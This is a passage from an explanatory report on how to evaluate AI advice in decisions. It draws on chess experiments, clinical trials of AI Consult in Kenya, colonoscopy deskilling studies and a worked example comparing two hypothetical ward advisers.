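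Zhang and colleagues also describe two medical systems that guide attention without recommending a decision. One, by Lindvall and colleagues, shows pathologists the parts of an image that may contain a tumour, but not how it classified them. The designers made it highly sensitive, so a pathologist who finds no cancer in those parts can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. This works only if checking the extra regions it flags takes little time. The other, a redesigned sepsis tool, suggests laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about the patient's outcome. It leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, but it could fail if the laboratory is too slow for the results to affect treatment.

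### Naming the move or marking the moment

Advice on one decision can affect the next. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, the AI named the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it marked the same moments as critical without suggesting a move, which they call an attention signal. In the rest, it gave no help.

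Action signals improved the immediate decision more than attention signals did, but players who received them made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, when they were on their own again. Attention signals made players slow down and think, which improved both the immediate decision and the later moves. Either kind of signal was better than no help.

The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it partly to reduced effort. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. The decline may also occur because the best move belongs to a plan the player has not understood, leaving them in an unfamiliar position. Woods's engineer faced the same difficulty when the wiring program stopped with five wires unplaced. If this is the cause, extra effort alone might not be enough, and players would need to know the idea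 behind the move.

An evaluator who scores only the decision that the advice concerns would miss this effect. Suppose naming the move raises accuracy by 10 percentage points at that moment but lowers it by 2 points on each later move, while marking the moment raises accuracy by 6 points and then by 1 point on each later move. Naming the move then has the higher total after one later move (8 points to 7) but the lower total after two (6 to 8). INSEAD Knowledge does not give the size of the actual effects, so it is unclear how many moves attention signals need in practice to match the total gain from naming the move.

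Attention signals leave almost all the thinking to the user, so they work best for people who can do it. They gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but less experienced players gained less. They also require time to think, so a pilot on course for a collision needs an instruction to turn or climb instead of a message that the moment is critical.

The chess experiment may also overstate the value of attention signals, because the AI's evaluation of the position was extremely accurate. Players who saw the signal knew that a careful search was worthwhile, whereas a nurse who has answered many false alerts has less reason to search carefully after the next one.

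### Evidence for and against, and thinking first

Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in 2023 to help people test their own ideas. He argues that recommendations take control away from decision-makers and do not fit the way people reach decisions. In evaluative AI, the person considers a possible answer and the system provides evidence for and against it, without recommending one. For example, a pilot who asks about Hanover might learn that it has good ground connections to Hamburg but is likely to be crowded, and could then ask about Berlin.

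The sketching version of the old flight planner worked in a similar way and suggests how this could go wrong. Pilots proposed routes, and the computer calculated how much time and fuel each would take. That exposed weaknesses in the routes they drew, but it could not help them find a better route they hadn't thought of. The evidence can also be incomplete. A system with no traffic data could list several points for and against Hanover but omit the most important one, and the list might look thorough enough to discourage further questions.

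A fair test would compare evaluative AI with recommendations from the same model. It should include cases where the best option is not obvious and cases where the system lacks a decisive fact. The evaluator should record which options people considered as well as which they chose, because someone who makes a wrong decision may have misjudged the evidence or never looked at the right option.

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they can use it. Zhang and colleagues list three methods: asking for an initial decision before showing the advice, delaying the advice, and making people wait before the next task. They conclude from earlier experiments that these methods get people to engage with the problem, but that users dislike them. People also get no help while they form their own view, which is when a pilot may most need information about weather and fuel.

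Some of the pilots in the 2024 study suggested this approach themselves. They wanted recommendations to appear only after they had made up their minds. One compared it to good practice in the cockpit, where the first officer may simply agree if the captain announces a preference too early.

Deciding first may protect people from bad advice, but it can also leave them attached to their first answer. The dermatologists described earlier, who also decided first, rarely switched when they were wrong and the AI was right. The three-step experiments that researchers use to study advice are also a form of cognitive forcing, so the method may partly cause this reluctance to switch.

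### A second person instead of advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, argue that people should not have to judge the AI's advice at all. They propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately, without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and settles it.

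When there are two possible answers, this is a majority vote in which the third vote is cast only if the first two disagree. People need to be good at the task itself, but they don't have to work out whether to trust the AI in each case. Berger and colleagues hope that working without advice will also preserve people's skills.

The researchers tested the idea on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of judgements from people who had worked without advice and calculated how often the procedure would have reached the right answer. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

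The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Four of the datasets also included task versions with explanations, which gave 16 further comparisons. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of these, about as accurate in 2 and less accurate in 3.

The reason for the gain lies in the disagreements. The table applies the researchers' average figures to 100 cases.

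| | Cases | Right if the first person sees the advice | Right if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| All disagreements | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, agreed with the AI much more often. This improved accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was 11.89 points less accurate than giving advice. The same cases tend to be difficult for people and AI systems, so the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

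If everyone's errors are independent, a simple formula gives the expected accuracy, where *p* is the accuracy of each person and *a* is the accuracy of the AI:

**accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap***

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The second person's accuracy replaces the two reliance ratios used earlier to describe how people respond to advice.

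For the doctor in the earlier fracture example, *p* was 0.6 and *a* was 0.7. The formula gives 0.42 + 0.11 + 0.17 = 0.70, compared with the 0.67 the doctor achieved with advice. The procedure would therefore have done only as well as the AI alone.

The second person is little help when people are poor at the task. In the hotel review experiment, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives an accuracy of about 69%, far below the AI's own. The procedure did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all from this experiment.

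The second person's accuracy therefore matters. Among the least accurate third of participants, the procedure was 17 points better than advice when the second person came from the most accurate third, but about 1 point worse when the second person also came from the least accurate third. A hospital could have junior doctors make the first judgement and ask a senior doctor to settle disagreements.

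The second judgement also takes another person's time. The AI and the first person disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On the average figures in the table, a hospital would need 34 extra judgements to get 3.5 more right answers, or about ten per extra right answer. The comparison is therefore between one person with advice and a procedure that sometimes uses two people. It might be fairer to compare that procedure with one that gives the first person advice and spends the same extra hours on second opinions in doubtful cases.

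Berger and colleagues combined past judgements rather than running the procedure with people working together. In a real hospital, the second doctor would probably know that the case was in dispute, and might work harder on it or try to guess which answer was the AI's. The procedure also accepts every answer that the first person and the AI agree on, so nobody checks the cases where both give the same wrong answer.

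Comparing independent judgements suits decisions with a few fixed answers, such as whether to take a biopsy. A nurse and an AI could write treatment plans that differ in a dozen details, and someone would have to decide which differences count as disagreement. The first person also works without the help with gathering information that nearly all the pilots valued most.

Even for a yes-or-no decision, the better choice depends on which errors do more harm. In the table, calling in a second person corrects 7.8 more of the first person's errors per 100 cases than giving advice does, but lets through 4.3 more of the AI's errors. If an AI error that gets through does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an uncorrected human error, giving advice is safer despite its lower accuracy.

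## Effects on work and skill after deployment

Berger and colleagues hope that judging without advice will preserve people's skills, but an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether it does. Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the control of industrial plants, wrote about the loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has mostly watched may no longer be good at running the plant by hand, and a new operator may never get the practice needed to become good at it. Yet stepping in often takes more skill than routine work, because something has already gone wrong.

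AI advice removes less practice than full automation, and people may even learn from it. A laboratory session is too short to show whether their skills decline or improve. The fact-checkers described earlier made less effort when the AI was certain, but that doesn't show that they had lost the ability. Participants also rarely have a full waiting room or a slow computer, so researchers don't see how advice changes the workload or how people work around the advice.

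### Clinicians' errors in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks it in the background. A green mark means the tool has no concerns, and a yellow mark offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

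*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) measured the clinicians' errors instead of the model's. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

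The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work and found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in testing before the launch. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for the advice to help. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

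In the comparison group, the equivalent figure stayed at about 40%. Penda could measure this because the AI also checked that group's notes in a "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts without showing them. Clinicians appear to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who did not.

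However, clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the physicians who checked for errors judged only the notes. Physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Better notes but similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

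After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

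In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had used the tool. Better recorded decisions may not have changed the outcome much because about 98% of patients had no treatment failure anyway. Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician said the tool had helped them find an infant's heart defect that they would otherwise have missed. An earlier diagnosis like that could matter a great deal without preventing a treatment failure in the next 14 days.

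Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Most clinics therefore cannot judge a tool by patient outcomes alone and need measures that show problems sooner.

### Finding polyps with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

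Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the system was on. They compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived.

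| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that compared only the last two rows would show a gain of 2.9 points from using AI. But detection with AI (third row) was 3.1 points below the original rate, a difference that could be due to chance. If using AI makes doctors worse at detection without it, a trial in which the same doctors do examinations both with and without AI will overstate its benefit.

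The fall may have had other causes. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, possibly because those rates had been unusually high by chance.

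Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the AI's marks, and so searched less carefully without them. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and it seems unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. If so, a reminder to search the whole bowel might help more than retraining.

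A longer study found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at examinations without AI, while the others showed no change. The team included developers of the system, and none of the doctors were beginners, who may be most at risk of losing skill. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI reduces unaided detection and, if it does, whether the effect lasts.

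### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The Polish study has a weakness common to evaluations of AI in hospitals. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) reviewed tools that predict problems such as sepsis and found that many evaluations simply compared results before and after launch. This comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period.

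After a San Diego hospital introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers compared 145 days after the launch with 705 days before it. The periods covered different mixes of seasons, and the hospital may have improved its sepsis care in other ways. A hospital may also buy a tool because of an unusually bad few months, in which case results would probably improve without it.

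The tool can also affect the data that evaluators use to judge it. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents an emergency, the alert may look like a false alarm. Some models use how often nurses check a patient's vital signs as an input, so their predictions may partly reflect nurses' existing worries.

A comparison group that goes without the tool over the same period removes many of these problems:

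**effect of the AI = change where staff got the AI − change where they did not**

If detection had also fallen from 27% to 23% at similar Polish centres without AI, other causes would account for 4 points of the 6-point fall at the centres with AI, and the AI would account for at most 2.

The comparison group must stay separate from clinicians who use the tool, because colleagues learn from one another. One Penda clinician thought that the better notes written by AI Consult users had influenced colleagues who did not have it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the tool to whole clinics at different times, in random order. They can then compare each clinic with its own earlier results, and use the clinics still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

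### Rusty intuition and the work of checking

Staff may notice changes before they show up in the figures. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 people at a North American hospital system that had begun to use AI to plan radiation treatment. They included cancer doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to deliver the dose. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

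By the hospital's figures, planning was 15% faster and plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," meaning that they less often sensed something wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

This is better evidence of what staff experienced than of how much skill they lost. In an informal exercise, a couple of people made a plan without the AI and took longer than they used to, but the researchers report no times from before or after. The study had no comparison group, and during the year the researchers also added a feature that showed who had changed a plan and why, so staff were not responding to the AI alone.

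Some staff found their own ways to stay in practice. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running the AI, and the closest guess won a coffee. If the team recorded these guesses, it could also see whether people were losing their sense of what a good plan looks like.

Checking advice also takes effort, which may cancel out some of what the AI saves. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, covering 2,885 health professionals, that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires. The clearest benefits came from software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation. Users felt less time pressure and made less effort, and their odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47).

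The average effect on burnout is very uncertain. It combines only three studies, and in a new setting the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06, a 94% reduction in the odds, to 3.82, nearly four times the odds. The users had also volunteered to adopt the software early. For AI that reads images or supports clinical decisions, which is closer to the advice discussed here, the results were mixed, and some staff reported a higher workload. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as very low. None of the studies used a validated measure of the burden of checking.

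### What to measure after deployment

**Unaided performance** needs a baseline test before staff begin to use the AI. The evaluator can then repeat the test every few months, with staff from a site without the AI as a comparison. Routine work alone may not provide enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a study needs about 820 examinations in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged only about 40 each. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known polyps would give a more precise result for each one.

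Recordings and routine work also measure different things, because people try harder when they know they are being tested. If doctors do well on the recordings but find fewer polyps on days when the AI is off, they still have the skill but are not using it fully. If they do worse on both, they may need more practice. At Penda, the evaluator could hide the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks while still recording them in shadow mode. A rise in red alerts would suggest that users had relied on the reminders instead of learning from them.

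**Time spent checking** includes opening the advice, comparing it with the record and correcting it. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians with the tool made one fewer treatment error per 13.9 visits, so the extra 3.4 minutes per visit amount to about 48 minutes of clinicians' time for each treatment error avoided. This figure is rough because the extra time also helped prevent other errors, and because the median consultation in the later trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Evaluators should look at very short checks as well as long ones, because a clinician who approves every plan within seconds is probably not examining it.

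**Reasons for overrides** are more informative than the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The override rate is therefore 23% if partly following advice counts as accepting it and 81% if it doesn't.

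Neither figure shows whether the clinicians were right. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the clinician had followed the advice at least partly, since there were only 232 outright rejections. A high override rate can also be reasonable. Amusa and colleagues describe a warning system at Duke University's hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, probably because many of the patients were stable.

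The evaluator should therefore ask staff for a brief reason when they reject advice.

| Reason | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The advice was wrong for this patient | Correct the model or its instructions |
| Staff had already done it | Give the AI more recent information |
| The clinic could not do it | Provide what is missing or suggest an alternative |
| Nobody saw the advice in time | Change when or where it appears |
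| The clinician disagreed | Have a specialist review the case |

Busy clinicians may pick whichever reason for rejecting advice is quickest to select, so evaluators should compare the reasons given in a sample of cases with the patient records. The sample should also include cases where clinicians accepted the advice, because they give no reason for accepting a recommendation, even when it is wrong.

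**Errors caught by staff** show whether people still protect patients from the AI's mistakes:

**catch rate = AI errors that staff corrected before acting ÷ all AI errors found**

Suppose the AI makes 40 errors in a month and staff catch 30 of them (75%). A year later, a better version makes only 20 errors a month, but staff have become less watchful and catch 8 (40%). Missed errors have risen from 10 to 12. Someone who tracked only the number caught might see the fall from 30 to 8 purely as an improvement.

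An independent reviewer has to check a random sample of cases to find the errors that staff missed, because voluntary reports are not enough. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the first study, although, judging by the physicians' ratings, roughly half of all visits included a treatment error of some kind.

These measures have to continue after launch, because both the AI and its surroundings change. Amusa and colleagues found few published accounts of continued monitoring. They cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, after which the hospital temporarily switched it off. A count of alerts per 100 patients would have revealed that problem. When a supplier releases a new version of a model, the hospital can run it in shadow mode first, then repeat the tests with staff.

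### When a skill can reasonably lapse

Some losses of skill are harmless. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish study. They argue that people have always handed tasks to reliable tools such as calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps could spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

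A simple calculation shows how reliable the AI has to be. Let *g* be the gain in detection when the AI is working, compared with what staff achieved before they had it, and let *d* be the loss when they now work without it. Average detection is at least as good as before if the AI is unavailable in no more than this share of cases:

**g ÷ (g + d)**

If the AI adds 2 percentage points and staff without it do 6 points worse than before, overall performance falls once the AI is unavailable in more than 2/8, or 25%, of cases. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. With that 8-point gain and the same 6-point loss, the limit would be 57%. But if the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without AI, the true gain is smaller. The Polish figures show no gain over the original rate, so the AI could not make up for any loss of skill,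 however rarely it was unavailable.

The formula covers only cases where the AI is visibly unavailable. When the AI is working but wrong, noticing the mistake may require the skill that has lapsed. For example, a doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided will not see the ones that the AI misses.

A hospital that wants to let a skill lapse should therefore have evidence that the AI is reliable on that hospital's patients, including unusual ones, and that staff or a second system catch most of the AI's serious errors. It should also rehearse, under realistic conditions, its fallback for when the AI is unavailable. Postponing a routine colonoscopy until the AI works again may be safe, but a patient with sepsis cannot wait. The rehearsal should include staff who trained with the AI from the start, because they lack the years of unaided practice that may let experienced colleagues manage without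 it.

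## Building an evaluation from several measures

An evaluator can combine the measures described so far in seven steps:

1. Name the decision and what must be protected.
2. Set a minimum for factual accuracy.
3. Choose cases from observed work.
4. Include good, mediocre and wrong advice.
5. Test representative users against an unaided group.
6. Report each measure separately.
7. Monitor the advice after release.

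In this example, a ward nurse must decide whether to call the hospital's emergency team to a patient who may be getting worse. The hospital is comparing two AI advisers, A and B, which use the same model and so make the same mistakes. A shows its recommendation at once. B first asks for the nurse's assessment, then shows its recommendation beside the readings it is based on. All the results for A and B are invented.

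### From the decision to the test cases

A thorough test can still check for the wrong things. Drawing on their experience of safety-critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build a system to its specification. The faults lay in the safety requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor. The evaluator should therefore start with what could go wrong on the ward. The worst outcome is a missed emergency, but unnecessary calls also take the team away from other patients, and nurses could lose the ability to spot an emergency themselves when the AI is down.

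It helps to turn this into a precise question. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a question must specify: the intervention, the comparison, the outcome, the population, the period and the way of expressing the effect. For the ward, the question could be "Among adults on our general wards over the next six months, by how many percentage points does the adviser change the share of emergencies in which somebody calls the team within 30 minutes, compared with usual care?" Nurses and the emergency team should help write it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University recommended defining success with experts in the field before developing the tool.

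The factual minimum covers simple mistakes, such as a misquoted blood pressure or a wrong dose. If the hospital will accept severe factual errors in at most 1% of answers, the evaluator needs about 300 answers with no such error, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for shortcuts. An adviser that fails this test is rejected, however well it supports judgement. An adviser that passes may still give wrong advice, because it can quote every reading correctly but recommend waiting when the nurse should call.

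For the most serious failures, no realistic number of test answers is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. Engineers often add a "guard", a simple, separate monitor that keeps the system within safe limits. On the ward, this could be a rule to call the team whenever the patient's breathing rate or blood pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the AI recommends.

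The evaluator then watches shifts to find out what makes the decision hard. The team may already be with another patient, or a daughter may have noticed confusion that nobody has recorded. The evaluator adds these details to the cases and uses the test of local fit described earlier to check whether the advice accounts for them.

The evaluator can get realistic advice by running the model on past patients and sorting its output into good, mediocre and wrong. Good advice is correct and complete. Mediocre advice might recommend a call but leave out the falling oxygen level that makes it urgent. Wrong advice should come from the model's real mistakes where possible. The evaluator again includes extra cases of wrong advice and weights the averages to correct for them.

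### Nurses with and without the advice

One trial shows why an evaluation needs a comparison group without AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

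Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model. Participants who used the models listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The unaided group had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often. Without that group, the researchers could not have known that the models had made people worse at identifying conditions.

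The loss had at least two causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants supplied more information later in 7 of those 16. Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, and the share was only slightly higher, at 38.7%, among the conditions participants listed.

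Nurses know more than the public about what to report, so the hospital has to test its own staff. It randomly assigns nurses with different levels of experience to A, B or no AI, and all of them judge the same patients.

| | No AI | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions where the advice is right | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| Right decisions where the advice is wrong | 64% | 35% | 60% |
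| Average if 5% of the advice is wrong | 77.3% | 85.4% | 82.8% |

Nurses without AI also do worse in the wrong-advice cases, so these cases are harder, but A's users do 29 points worse in them than unaided nurses, compared with 4 points for B's users. Because both advisers still improve the average, the hospital should report each row separately, along with the time per decision, whether nurses noticed doubtful advice and how often the advice obstructed them. If the hospital combined these measures into one score, an adviser's speed could offset the harm done by its wrong advice.

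### When the lower average is the better choice

Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong. The average with A is 88(1 − *w*) + 35*w*, and with B it is 84(1 − *w*) + 60*w*. The two are equal when 4(1 − *w*) = 25*w*, which gives *w* = 4/29, or about 14%. Below that, A has the better average.

This treats every failure as equally bad. On the ward, most ordinary failures might be unnecessary calls, while most failures after wrong advice might be missed emergencies. Let *k* be the cost of a failure in a wrong-advice case, when a failure in any other case costs 1. With 5% wrong advice, the cost per 100 cases is:

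- for A, 95 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.65 × *k* = 11.4 + 3.25*k*
- for B, 95 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.40 × *k* = 15.2 + 2*k*

B is better once *k* exceeds 3.8/1.25, or about 3. The threshold rises as wrong advice becomes rarer.

| Share of advice that is wrong | B is better if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 7.8 |
| 1% | 15.8 |

The hospital should settle on a value for *k* before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it would be easy to pick one that favours the preferred product. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described ranking risks by the probability of an event multiplied by how undesirable it is. People will disagree about how undesirable an event is, so the hospital should publish the range of *k* for which its choice holds. If everyone thinks a missed emergency is at least ten times as bad as an unnecessary call, they can choose B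 at a 5% error rate without agreeing on an exact figure.

### Monitoring the choice

The choice also depends on *w*, which can change after release. If a hospital chose A when *w* was 5%, A would be the wrong choice if *w* rose to 20%. The hospital therefore needs to keep checking random samples of advice, along with the measures of skill, overrides and caught errors described in the previous section.

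Measuring the effect on patients is harder. Kosmidis and colleagues searched for nursing-related studies that could support conclusions about cause and effect, and found only ten evaluations of AI tools in use. Some reported benefits, while several of the controlled estimates showed no clear effect. One of the ten, by Gallo and colleagues, suits the ward example. When a patient's risk score passed a threshold, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, because the two groups should have been much alike except for the alert.

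A hospital with a fixed threshold can do this without withholding alerts from anyone who would normally trigger one. But the method uses only patients near the threshold (963 of the 9,938 in that study), so it can't show what the alert does for the sickest. It also measures the combined effect of the alert and the discussion. Kosmidis and colleagues consider that the right thing to measure, since a hospital introduces a way of working along with the model.

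### Cost and sample size

Harmful effects of wrong advice can take fewer judgements to detect than small differences in benefit. The evaluator needs about 62 independent judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point difference between A and B in wrong-advice cases. Detecting the 4-point difference in the other cases with the same probability takes about 1,180 per group.

Judgements by the same nurse are not independent, which raises both numbers. If each nurse judges 15 cases with right advice and 5 with wrong advice, and the correlation between results from the same nurse is 0.05, the study needs about 15 nurses per group for the first comparison and 134 for the second. A hospital that can't run the larger study could still learn from the smaller one that A is dangerous when wrong. The smaller study should use more than five wrong-advice cases in total and give different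 nurses different ones, or the result may depend on a few unusual patients.

Published trials have had similar limits. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Scores were 2 percentage points higher with GPT-4 (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). A trial that imprecise could not distinguish A from B when the advice was right. In another trial, with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores for managing patients by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case, which a ward nurse might not have.

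Cost affects what people choose to measure. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier at the workshop, and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind suggested looking for cheaper proxies. Weidinger also warned against measuring a risk just because it is easy to measure. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap tests first. The automated check of facts can rule out some advisers, and a small study of wrong advice can rule out others, so only the rest need a large trial.

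### New models, disputed scores and tuning

By the time Bean and colleagues published, about 16 months after collecting their data, newer models had replaced the three they tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them will do better.

The observed cases, the scoring rules and the results of unaided nurses remain useful when the model is updated. The evaluator can run the new version on the same cases overnight to see which advice has changed. If the wording and the errors are much the same, a small group of nurses may be enough to confirm the earlier result. If the new version makes a new kind of error, it needs a new trial. Comparing new users with the earlier unaided group is riskier than randomising again, because staff and training may have changed.

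Scoring is another weak point, since experts often disagree about the right decision. In Bean's trial, three doctors revised each description until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The ward evaluator could do the same, and not tell the people scoring written decisions which nurses had AI. However, revising a case until everyone agrees removes the ambiguity that makes real cases hard. The evaluator should therefore keep some disputed cases, report their results separately, and give credit for any course of action that a reasonable expert would defend.

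Developers may also tune an adviser to the test, which makes its score a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe how Google DeepMind separates the tests that developers use to improve a model from "assurance evaluations", which use prompts the developers can't see. They also warn that benchmarks are useful only for a limited time because the questions may end up in training data.

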